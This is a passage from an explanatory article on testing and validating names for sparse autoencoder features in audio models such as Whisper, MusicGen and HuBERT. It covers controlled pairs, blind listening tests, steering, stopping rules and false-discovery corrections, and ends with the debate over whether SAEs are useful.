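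Singh and colleagues compared four Gemini captioners, and the oldest got higher CLAP scores than the newer ones. The scores don't show why. The older model may have written better labels, or its labels may have been shorter, vaguer or closer in style to the captions CLAP was trained on.

A more basic problem is that CLAP compares a name with the clip, not with the feature's activations. A name that is true of the whole clip scores well even if the feature responds to one brief sound in it. Scoring the name against clips where the feature is inactive would help, because a broad name like "electronic music" would fit many of those clips equally well.

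CLAP has some value as a rough guide. Its scores, like the listeners' ratings in Singh and colleagues' study, were higher for the Essentia tags than for Gemini's labels. However, both measures used only clips that activated the feature, so both could be biased toward broad names.

### Near misses

Inactive clips chosen at random make a test too easy. The name "consonant k" can pass a test against birdsong and rain even if the feature also responds to "t". In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) address this problem in language models by searching for inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones. These sentences were better at proving descriptions wrong, and they exposed biases in existing methods.

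Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also divide each description into components, so that it can cover a feature with more than one meaning, and refine it through a branching series of revisions. For an audio feature, the components might be "applause" and "steady rain", and a researcher could test each separately. If both pass, the next step would be to look for a single property, such as broadband noise, that explains them.

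A researcher can find near misses in sound by looking for inactive clips whose activations in the audio model are close to those of the active clips. If these clips fit the name, the name needs narrowing. The researcher should then test the narrower name on fresh clips, because any name will fit the clips used to correct it.

### Controlled pairs

Clips from a dataset differ in many ways at once, so even a near miss may not show which difference matters. A controlled pair consists of two sounds that differ, as far as possible, in one property. Sadov's 200-feature dictionary for Whisper tiny has a feature, number 30, whose top clips suggest the name "th". Four pairs of words would test that name:

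| Pair | Main difference | If the name "th" is right |
|---|---|---|
| "thin" and "tin" | First consonant | Active only in "thin" |
| "thin" and "fin" | Two similar, quiet hisses | Active only in "thin" |
| "thigh" and "thy" | Whether the vocal folds vibrate | Active in both |
| "Thomas" and "Tom" | Spelling of the same "t" sound | Inactive in both |

The last pair is worth including because Whisper learns to write text, so a feature active at the start of "Thomas" might be responding to the spelling Whisper is about to produce instead of the sound.

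One speaker saying "thin" and "fin" once each would be weak evidence. Suppose instead that 20 speakers record both words, and the feature is stronger in "thin" for 18 of them. If the feature were equally likely to be stronger in either word, it would be stronger in "thin" for 18 or more speakers only about twice in 10,000 tries.

Editing a recording allows tighter control than making a new one. An engineer can replace a word's first consonant with another and leave the rest of the word identical. The edit may leave a click, so both recordings in the pair should be cut at the same place.

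Researchers can also test a name by inserting the suspected trigger into examples where the name doesn't apply. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested features that were much more active on reasoning than on other text. They inserted a few of each feature's most activating words, such as "wait" or "let", into text with no reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, this activated 45% to 90% of the features. For the remaining features they examined, a language model wrote passages that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and reworded reasoning so that it no longer activated the feature. None of the features met their criteria for tracking reasoning itself.

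They also offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Reasoning takes many forms, so its representation varies in many directions, while a word such as "wait" gives a steady signal in one direction. In their simplified model, a sparsity penalty preserves the steady signal and suppresses most of the variation. If the same applies to audio, a feature named "nervous speech" might actually respond to audible breaths. Researchers could test this by adding a breath to a calm recording and removing the breaths from a nervous one.

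### Blind listening with decoy clips

When a name depends on a listener's judgement, a controlled pair is hard to make, but people can take the prediction test themselves. They read the name, listen to clips without seeing any plots, and decide whether the feature should be active in each. The clips should be in random order and include ones that activate the feature weakly, ones that activate it strongly, near misses and unrelated clips.

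Tian and colleagues' human check provides a good model for the decoys. Annotators compared 102 passages with examples that activated a feature, without knowing where each passage came from:

- 24 were real passages that activated the feature.
- 16 were passages written for a different feature.
- 62 were passages written for this feature that had failed to activate it.

The annotators rated 83% of the real passages and 79% of the failed ones "indistinguishable" from the examples. They rated all 16 passages from other features as weakly related or unrelated. The failed passages were therefore good examples that the features had missed. Without the other two groups, careless or generous rating could have explained the 79%.

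In audio, playing listeners clips that activate the feature would show whether they can hear the pattern at all. If they say the name doesn't fit those clips, the clips may be too short or the pattern too subtle, and the test can't show whether the name is right. Giving some listeners a decoy name that belongs to another feature also helps, because it shows how much of the apparent agreement comes from suggestion.

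The test needs more clips than most studies have used. A listener who guesses will get at least 8 out of 10 clips right about 5% of the time. In Diwan and colleagues' study, crowd workers were right 64.4% of the time with accepted names. That is between 6 and 7 clips out of 10, which for one feature could easily be luck. With 40 clips, a listener who guesses will get at least 26 right (65%) only about 4% of the time.

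### Changing the feature's strength

A name that predicts activity still doesn't show that the feature affects what the model does. Steering tests this by changing the feature's strength while the model runs. Singh and colleagues steered MusicGen by adding a feature's direction to the layer's activations:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\beta\,W_{dec,j}$$

Here $x$ is the original list of activations, $W_{dec,j}$ is the direction of feature $j$, $\beta$ is the feature's highest strength in its top clips, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to steer. They generated music from the prompt "Simple melody" with $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, then used CLAP to measure whether steering made the music more like the feature's top ten clips.

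Steering made the music more like the clips for 268 of the 1,071 features, with rates from 15.3% to 35.1% depending on the dictionary. For the other three quarters, the music became no more like the clips, and perhaps less. Full-strength steering may have damaged the sound in some of these cases, so a failure doesn't prove that the name is wrong. The automated test included no comparison with random directions, so some of the 268 successes may be luck.

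Singh and colleagues did include that comparison in a listening test. They took the 50 features that had steered best and asked ten people to complete ten trials each. In each trial, the listener heard a clip typical of one feature and chose the closest match from unsteered music, music steered in a random direction of equal size, and music steered with the feature. Listeners chose the music steered with the feature in 66 of 100 trials, compared with about 33 expected from guessing, and each alternative in 17.

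Steering these features produced sounds that people recognised as similar to the features' clips. This supports a link between what activates a feature and what it produces. It doesn't test the names, because the listeners matched one sound with another, and the result would be the same if every label were wrong.

Faisal and colleagues' steering test depended more directly on the names. They selected features whose names related to an emotion or gender, changed them in Qwen2-Audio, and counted how often the model's answer moved to the target. Answers changed from neutral to happy in 75% of samples, from female to male in 61%, and from happy to angry in 47%. Steering raw units moved the answer to the target in only 4% to 13% of samples. They reported no comparison with unrelated SAE features, which would show how much of the effect depended on choosing features with the right names.

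Sadov reversed feature 30 in Whisper tiny, the "th" feature, by setting its multiplier to −1. The letters "th" disappeared from several parts of the transcript. This is encouraging because the effect supports the name that the top clips suggested. But the result comes from a single recording, and Sadov did not count how many other letters changed or reverse other features. If reversing feature 30 also removed "f" and "s", a better name would be "quiet hissing consonants".

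*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) shows why it matters to look for such side effects. One feature in the language model Llama 3.1 8B had the automatic description "references to coffee", but it was also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature apparently responded to the letters "coff". A researcher who steered it only in conversations about drinks would have found good evidence for the mistaken coffee description.

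Ronge and colleagues also found that steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the surrounding text. A fair test should therefore cover several strengths and inputs, with an unrelated feature of similar strength as a control. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera proposes a statistical test based on runs with and without a feature. Researchers can stop the test at any sample size without raising the risk of a false positive.

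### When the effect is easier to name than the triggers

A feature can have a simple effect even when its triggers seem unrelated. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The passages that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The effect can be described in one word, but describing the triggers means describing much of how the model predicts words about reputation, since many different passages can lead up to one.

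In that study, features with low fuzzing scores tended slightly to have effects that were easier to interpret. So some features that seem impossible to name from their top examples may only need a different kind of test.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, explain how the two can come apart. The encoder weights determine what activates a feature, and the decoder weights determine what the feature adds to the model's activations. These are separate lists of numbers, so either may have a clear meaning without the other. Liu and Deng compare each with the vectors that a language model uses for words:

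$$\text{read}_j(v) = w^{enc}_j \cdot e_v \qquad \text{write}_j(v) = \text{norm}(w^{dec}_j) \cdot u_v$$

Here $w^{enc}_j$ and $w^{dec}_j$ are the encoder and decoder weights for feature $j$, $e_v$ is the input vector for word $v$, and $u_v$ is the vector the model uses to score $v$ as the next word. The norm is the rescaling the model applies before it scores the next word. A high read score means the word tends to activate the feature, and a high write score means the feature makes the word more likely. Both scores can be calculated without example passages.

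Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if its ten highest-scoring words were similar in spelling and meaning and its scores were concentrated on a few words. Using write scores, an average of 24% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. These shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set by inspecting examples, so they don't show that the other three quarters can't be named.

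Llama 3.1 8B showed the clearest separation by layer between coherent read scores and coherent write scores. In its early layers, many features had coherent read scores but almost none had coherent write scores. In the last layer, more than half had coherent write scores, while coherent read scores had almost disappeared after the first third of the network. A researcher who looked only at what triggers a feature would therefore name early features well but could miss what many late ones do.

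Liu and Deng confirmed the effects in running models by setting semantic features to zero. They compared the change in the score of each feature's top word with the change from removing another feature of similar size that was active at the same point. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model.

Other features had no clear word on either side but strongly affected attention, which controls how much each position in a text draws on the others. Removing one kind of attention feature typically changed the target attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a matched feature did. "Controls which earlier words the model uses here" may describe such a feature accurately, but nobody would find that description by comparing the passages that activate the feature.

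Feature 7744 in Sadov's Whisper large-v3 dictionary may be an audio example. It is active in gaps between words, but only where a comma would be expected. Describing those gaps by sound alone would probably require a combination of pauses, pitch and sentence structure. When Sadov multiplied the feature by 100, the transcript filled with commas. "Adds commas" is a simple name for that effect, although the test again used one recording, and a hundredfold increase is far outside the feature's normal range.

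The weight calculation would be fairly easy to try on the parts of Qwen2-Audio that produce text. It is less useful for MusicGen, whose output tokens each stand for about 20 milliseconds of sound. A list of the tokens a feature makes more likely would mean nothing to a reader, so the researcher would have to generate music and listen. HuBERT outputs neither words nor sound, so its features' effects would be visible only through another system that uses its activations.

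*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to describe a feature directly from its decoder direction. The method worked on features outside its training data and, with a small added component, on features from other language models. It could suggest names for features whose top examples are confusing, but those names would need the same tests as any others.

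## When should a researcher stop trying to name a feature?

A researcher should usually stop once an easier check explains the feature another way, or once a proposed name and one revision have both failed a blind listening test. More work makes sense if the feature strongly affects what the model does. There doesn't seem to be an accepted stopping rule for people who name features by ear. The checks below come from separate published studies, and nobody seems to have tested them in sequence.

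### What listening costs

Singh and colleagues estimate that it would take 18.2 hours to hear ten clips once for each of 655 features, only 1% of one MusicGen dictionary. Doing the same for all 65,536 features would take about 1,820 hours, most of a working year.

Text is quicker to inspect than audio. The three experts who used Kim and colleagues' tool on language-model features averaged 28 to 65 seconds per judgement, depending on the expert and the task. Listening to ten audio clips takes 100 seconds, not counting the time needed to make a judgement.

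*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that proposes, tests and revises descriptions of language-model features. With GPT-4o mini, it took about three minutes and $0.006 per feature. Audio would cost more to process, but probably still far less than an hour of a person's time, so it makes sense to first run every check that needs no listening.

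### Published stopping rules

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system ranks competing descriptions on seven measures after each round of revision. It stops when three conditions hold:

- The same description has stayed on top for consecutive rounds.
- Its average rank has improved by less than 0.5.
- New examples that shouldn't activate the feature reveal no further errors.

Otherwise it runs for a fixed number of rounds, such as five. If two descriptions do about equally well, it reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic.

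*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead stops when it has accepted or rejected every proposed description of a language-model feature, or when it reaches a maximum number of turns. It starts with four descriptions, writes text that should activate the feature if a description is right, and measures the activation. One feature had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but "won't" and "don't" did not activate it, so the system narrowed the description to "can't".

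These rules tell a program when to stop revising. They don't tell a person what to record if even the best description is poor.

The evidence that repeated revision helps is also mixed. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a revised description beat the original for 79% of features. But each original competed with four revisions, so a revision would win 80% of the time if all five were equally good. Han and colleagues provide better evidence. Text written from their descriptions activated the features more reliably than text written from existing labels, in all 12 combinations of model and layer. The descriptions were only modestly better at predicting activity in existing text, with gains between 0 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Han and colleagues tested ten features per layer.

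Kim and colleagues come closest to a set of final verdicts. Their experts sorted language-model features into five categories:

- The explanation is good.
- The explanation misses a pattern in the wording.
- The explanation misses a pattern in the context.
- The feature is noisy, with no coherent pattern.
- Two features divide one concept arbitrarily. For example, one feature was active on words beginning with "sta" except "state", which had its own feature.

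Each expert gave a final verdict on only 85 to 106 of the 16,384 features by hand, and a classifier extended those verdicts to the rest. Together, the verdicts placed 43% to 46% of the features in the noisy category, depending on the expert. Kim and colleagues compared both kinds of verdict with a carefully labelled reference set. The experts' own verdicts had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.65, averaged over the five categories, while the classifier's had scores of 0.23 to 0.29. An audio researcher who names a hundred features by hand should therefore be wary of letting a classifier judge the others.

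The five categories also don't cover features that mix several clear patterns. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such features may need their own category.

### An order of checks

The table starts with the checks that need no listening.

| Check | Result that ends the search | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Enough activity | Fewer than 30 recordings activate the feature | Unresolved |
| Stability across seeds | Other training runs have no matching feature, and removing this one barely affects the reconstruction | Likely artefact |
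| Fit to signal statistics | A formula predicts the feature's strength on new recordings | Signal statistic |
| Coherence of clips | Unrelated sounds each activate the feature on their own | Mixture |
| Coherence of clips | The feature misses some cases of its pattern, and a related feature is active instead | Fragment |
| Blind test of a name | Listeners who know only the name can pick out the active clips | Named |
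| Effect on the output | Changing the feature has a clear effect that a control feature doesn't have | Named, by its effect |
| Effect on the output | Changing the feature has no clear effect | Unresolved |

A feature should be active in at least 30 recordings: ten for writing a name and 20 for testing it. There is no upper limit, because a feature that is active in every recording may follow loudness or another property that varies all the time.

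A researcher can test whether a feature is stable by training a second SAE with a different seed and looking for a match. This takes a lot of computing, but one run covers the whole dictionary. A missing match should not be the only reason to stop trying to name a feature. Aparin and colleagues recovered only 7% of the features in layer 1 of HuBERT with a second seed, so a strict rule would mean giving up on naming the other 93%. The researcher should also check that a stable feature isn't limited to one dataset or recording site.

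A formula based on signal statistics should probably account for at least half of the variation in the feature's strength on new recordings, though any cut-off is a matter of judgement. It should also predict how the feature's strength changes when the researcher alters one of those statistics directly, for example by turning down the volume.

**Coherence.** The researcher starts listening at this step, using about ten clips from the feature's whole range of activation strengths and some similar clips that don't activate it. A feature labeled "mixture" or "fragment" can still have a description, such as "applause, and separately rain" or "laughter except giggles". Each part of the description needs its own test. If the listener hears no pattern, there is no name to test, and the researcher can go straight to examining the feature's effect on the output.

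Checking a feature's effect on the output comes last because it often means generating new audio and listening to it. This check can't be done with HuBERT alone, so a HuBERT feature remains unresolved if its proposed names have failed.

A feature marked "unresolved" may still be meaningful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that failing to find a clean feature doesn't prove that a model lacks a meaningful internal variable. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or dataset. The record should list these choices and every rejected name, so that someone else can resume the search without repeating failed attempts.

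### Twenty listening trials

In a simple version of the blind test, each trial has two clips, and only one activates the feature. The listener reads the proposed name and picks the clip that fits it better. Twenty trials with ten-second clips take just under seven minutes.

A listener who guesses is right half the time. The probability of getting at least 15 right is:

$$P(X \ge 15) = \frac{1}{2^{20}}\sum_{i=15}^{20}\binom{20}{i} = \frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.021$$

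$X$ is the number of correct answers, and $\binom{20}{i}$ is the number of ways to get exactly $i$ of the 20 trials right. Fifteen correct answers is a reasonable pass mark for a single name because it gives a false pass about 2% of the time.

Now suppose the listener has only 5 right after 10 trials. To reach 15, they must get all 10 remaining trials right. A guesser would do that about once in 1,000 attempts. Even if the name is good enough for the listener to be right 80% of the time, the chance is only $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, so the researcher should stop.

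With this rule, about 62% of tests with useless names would end after ten trials, which cuts their average length from 20 trials to about 14. A listener with a true accuracy of 80% gets at least 15 of 20 trials right about 80% of the time, and stopping early lowers that chance by only 0.3 percentage points.

Stopping early because the listener is doing well is riskier. A researcher who checks after every trial and stops at the first impressive score will accept too many useless names, unless the statistical test allows for repeated checking.

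Twenty trials are also too few to confirm a weak name reliably. The crowd workers in the Qwen3-TTS study were right 64.4% of the time with accepted names. A listener with that accuracy would get at least 15 out of 20 right only about 23% of the time. A name that fails the test probably isn't strong, but it may still be partly right.

Every revision gives a useless name another chance to pass by luck. If a researcher tries five names for a meaningless feature and tests each on fresh clips, the chance that at least one passes is about 10%. Stopping after one revision keeps it to about 4%. A researcher who wants to try more names should raise the pass mark.

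### Testing hundreds of names

A 2% error rate is a bigger problem across a whole dictionary of features. If a researcher tests one name for each of 500 meaningless features, about ten names will pass by chance.

How serious this is depends on how many good names there are. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false names among those the researcher accepts. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a common way to limit it. The researcher first calculates a p-value for each name, which is the probability that a guesser would do at least as well as the listener did. With $m$ names, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest position $i$ for which:

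$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

Here $p_{(i)}$ is the p-value at position $i$, and $q$ is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. The researcher accepts the names at positions 1 through $i$.

The table shows the expected results for 500 names with $q = 0.1$ if listeners are right 80% of the time with good names and 50% of the time with useless ones.

| | 100 good names | 20 good names |
|---|---:|---:|
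| Names with at least 15 right | 89 | 26 |
| False names among them | 8 | 10 |
| Pass mark after correction | 16 | 17 |
| Names accepted after correction | 65 | 9 |
| False names among them | 2 | Fewer than 1 |

When good names are rare, more than a third of the names that reach 15 are false, so the procedure raises the pass mark. Because this also rejects some good names, the researcher may want to give more trials to names that only just missed.

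A stricter approach limits the chance of accepting even one false name. Aparin and colleagues used one such correction, Holm–Bonferroni, when they compared 2,000 features with brain recordings. With 500 names and a 5% limit, even the best name would need 19 correct answers out of 20 to pass. A listener with a true accuracy of 80% would reach that score only 7% of the time, so this approach would reject nearly all the good names.

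Researchers can also estimate the false discovery rate by testing random directions as decoys. In the Qwen3-TTS study, 92 of 500 features received a name that passed, as did 17 of 500 random directions. If meaningless features pass as often as random directions, up to about 17 of the 92 accepted names, or 18%, could be false. The true share may be lower, because some random directions could follow a real pattern.

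### Knockoffs

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used a more elaborate kind of decoy to find language-model features related to sentiment. For every real feature, a program creates a knockoff, a column of artificial strengths. The knockoffs correlate with one another and with the other features just as the real features do, but they carry no extra information about whether a sentence is positive or negative.

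A classifier then learns to predict sentiment from the real features and the knockoffs together. The score for feature $j$ is:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the weight the classifier gives to the real feature, and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ is the weight it gives to the knockoff. If the feature has nothing to do with sentiment, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of very negative scores therefore indicates how many of the very positive ones are due to luck. The method picks the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies:

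$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

The symbol # stands for "the number of". Enkhbayar tested the 512 features with the highest average strength in a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. The formula then implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower.

The method limits the expected share of false discoveries only if the knockoffs imitate the real features well. Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, but the strengths of SAE features are never negative and are often exactly zero, so the real share could exceed 10%.

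Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the features represent noise or spurious correlations. That conclusion is too strong, because a feature could clearly represent the past tense and still have nothing to do with sentiment.

Knockoffs test whether a feature is linked to a label but don't test whether anyone can name it. An audio researcher could use them to find features linked to coughing and then try to name only those. The method could still select a feature for microphone hum if the coughs in the dataset came from one noisy clinic.

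### A false name or an abandoned pattern

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two raters examined 30 random features from each language-model dictionary and set a fairly high bar for calling a feature interpretable. The paper notes that they might still have been overconfident about some polysemantic features and might have missed abstract ones that were hard to spot.

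A false name usually does more harm than no name, because people stop looking once a feature has a name. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a language model feature that was automatically labeled as tracking third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Someone studying the model's grammar could have built an analysis on the wrong feature.

Automatic scores do not protect well against this error. When Kim and colleagues replaced their experts with fixed cut-offs on the scores, the cut-offs classified 58% of the noisy features in the reference set as well-explained.

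A researcher who marks a real pattern "unresolved" can return to it later, provided they keep the feature and the record. But abandoning the feature can be a serious error when missing something is dangerous. If a feature strongly affects a model that screens recordings for disease, it is worth spending an hour to find out whether it follows something like the hum of one clinic's microphone.

The chance of success matters too. Suppose that another half-hour of work has a one in 20 chance of producing a good name. Each name found this way costs about ten hours. That is poor value for a random feature, but it may be worthwhile in any of these cases:

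- Removing the feature causes a large change in the model's output.
- The feature accounts for much of the model's activity.
- Someone is about to make a decision that depends on what the feature means.

Kim and colleagues suggest sending only borderline features to additional experts, which would save time in audio too. Their three experts' combined verdicts scored 0.62, compared with about 0.4 for each expert's session alone. Most of the gain came from having more verdicts made by hand, and a little from majority voting.

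Important features may also be somewhat easier to name. *Interpretable Company Similarity with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used language-model features to group companies. The 1% of features that mattered to the most groups scored 77% to 80% for interpretability, compared with 62% for the average feature and 51% for random descriptions.

A feature can be useful even if it is hard to name. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared 90 SAEs trained on three language models. They measured how well each SAE's features could be described and how well those features steered the model's output. The rank correlation was only 0.30, so the SAE with better descriptions also steered better in about 65% of pairs. When the comparison used only features chosen for their strong effect on the next word, the correlation disappeared. These results compare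 whole SAEs, so they don't show whether individual features that are easier to describe also steer better.

### Using features without names

Aparin and colleagues used 100 SAE features to fix a fault in Whisper without naming any of the features. The fault is that Whisper sometimes transcribes speech when a recording contains only noise. Whisper also estimates the probability that a recording has no speech, and the team counted a false detection whenever this estimate was below 0.5 for a recording without speech.

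They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict these errors from the SAE features. They kept the 100 features with the largest weights and pushed each one in the direction that made an error less likely:

$$x' = W_{dec}\,(f(x) + \alpha s) + b_{dec}, \qquad s_j = -\text{sign}(\beta_j)$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the regression weight of feature $j$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the change. For all features outside the chosen 100, $s_j$ is 0. The table shows the average rate of false detections across three collections of noise and other non-speech sounds. It also shows the word error rate on clear speech, which is roughly the share of words that Whisper gets wrong.

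| Method | False detections | Word error rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whisper unchanged | 0.37 | 5.1% |
| SAE inserted, no features changed | 0.30 | 5.2% |
| 10 features changed, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.27 | 5.3% |
| 10 features changed, $\alpha = 3$ | 0.19 | 5.4% |
| 100 features changed, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.11 | 5.5% |
| 100 features changed, $\alpha = 3$ | Close to 0 | 98.4% |
| Simple steering without an SAE | 0.22 | 5.3% |

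Changing 100 features cut false detections by about 70%, with little damage to the transcripts. About a quarter of that improvement came from passing the activations through the SAE without changing any features. Most of that quarter came from one collection, WHAM, where the false detection rate fell from 0.51 to 0.36. Aparin and colleagues say this needs further study.

The simple method in the last row adds the average difference between activations for recordings that caused errors and activations for recordings that didn't. It performed worse than the SAE method, but it was still improving at the highest strength tested, so the comparison may understate its potential.

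Changing only ten features, but more strongly, roughly halved false detections. Changing 100 features reduced them further, and this didn't require naming the features, which would have taken hours. Names could still help predict side effects. For example, if some of the 100 features respond to whispering, the change might make Whisper miss quiet speech, and a test on clear audiobook recordings would not reveal that.

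### Is naming worth the effort?

The wider argument about SAEs depends partly on whether the user already knows what to look for. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. They reported that linear probes worked better and needed less compute. Partly for this reason, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority "for the moment".

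*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. Across 113 text classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than those trained on the original activations. The paper did not rule out other uses for SAEs.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept these results but argue that they concern known concepts. If you want to detect mentions of dogs, you can label some examples and train a probe on the activations. An SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in those activations, so a classifier that uses it starts at a disadvantage. An SAE is more useful when you don't know which concept to look for, because it can list thousands of candidates. You can then check which of them predict something of interest, such as which headlines people click on.

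This defence makes naming more important. A feature used for control, as in the Whisper experiment, can be useful without a name, but when the purpose is discovery, the name is the result. A social scientist learns very little from "Feature 2,417 predicts clicks", but "headlines that express surprise get more clicks" is a hypothesis they can test on new data.

The two sides were closer in 2026 than the argument suggests. Peng and colleagues, who presented their case at ICML that year, noted that SAEs were also starting to do better on known concepts. The Whisper result fits that trend, since the SAE method beat simple steering on false speech detection, a known problem. On the other side, Korznikov and colleagues cited a growing number of negative results as a reason to doubt that SAEs recover meaningful features at all. In its statement, DeepMind did not rule out returning to the subject,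 and it is unclear whether the team has since changed its priorities.

The best audio example of discovery so far is probably MuQ's ring of features for the fourth note of the key. A researcher who had settled for the name "E-flat chords" would have missed it.
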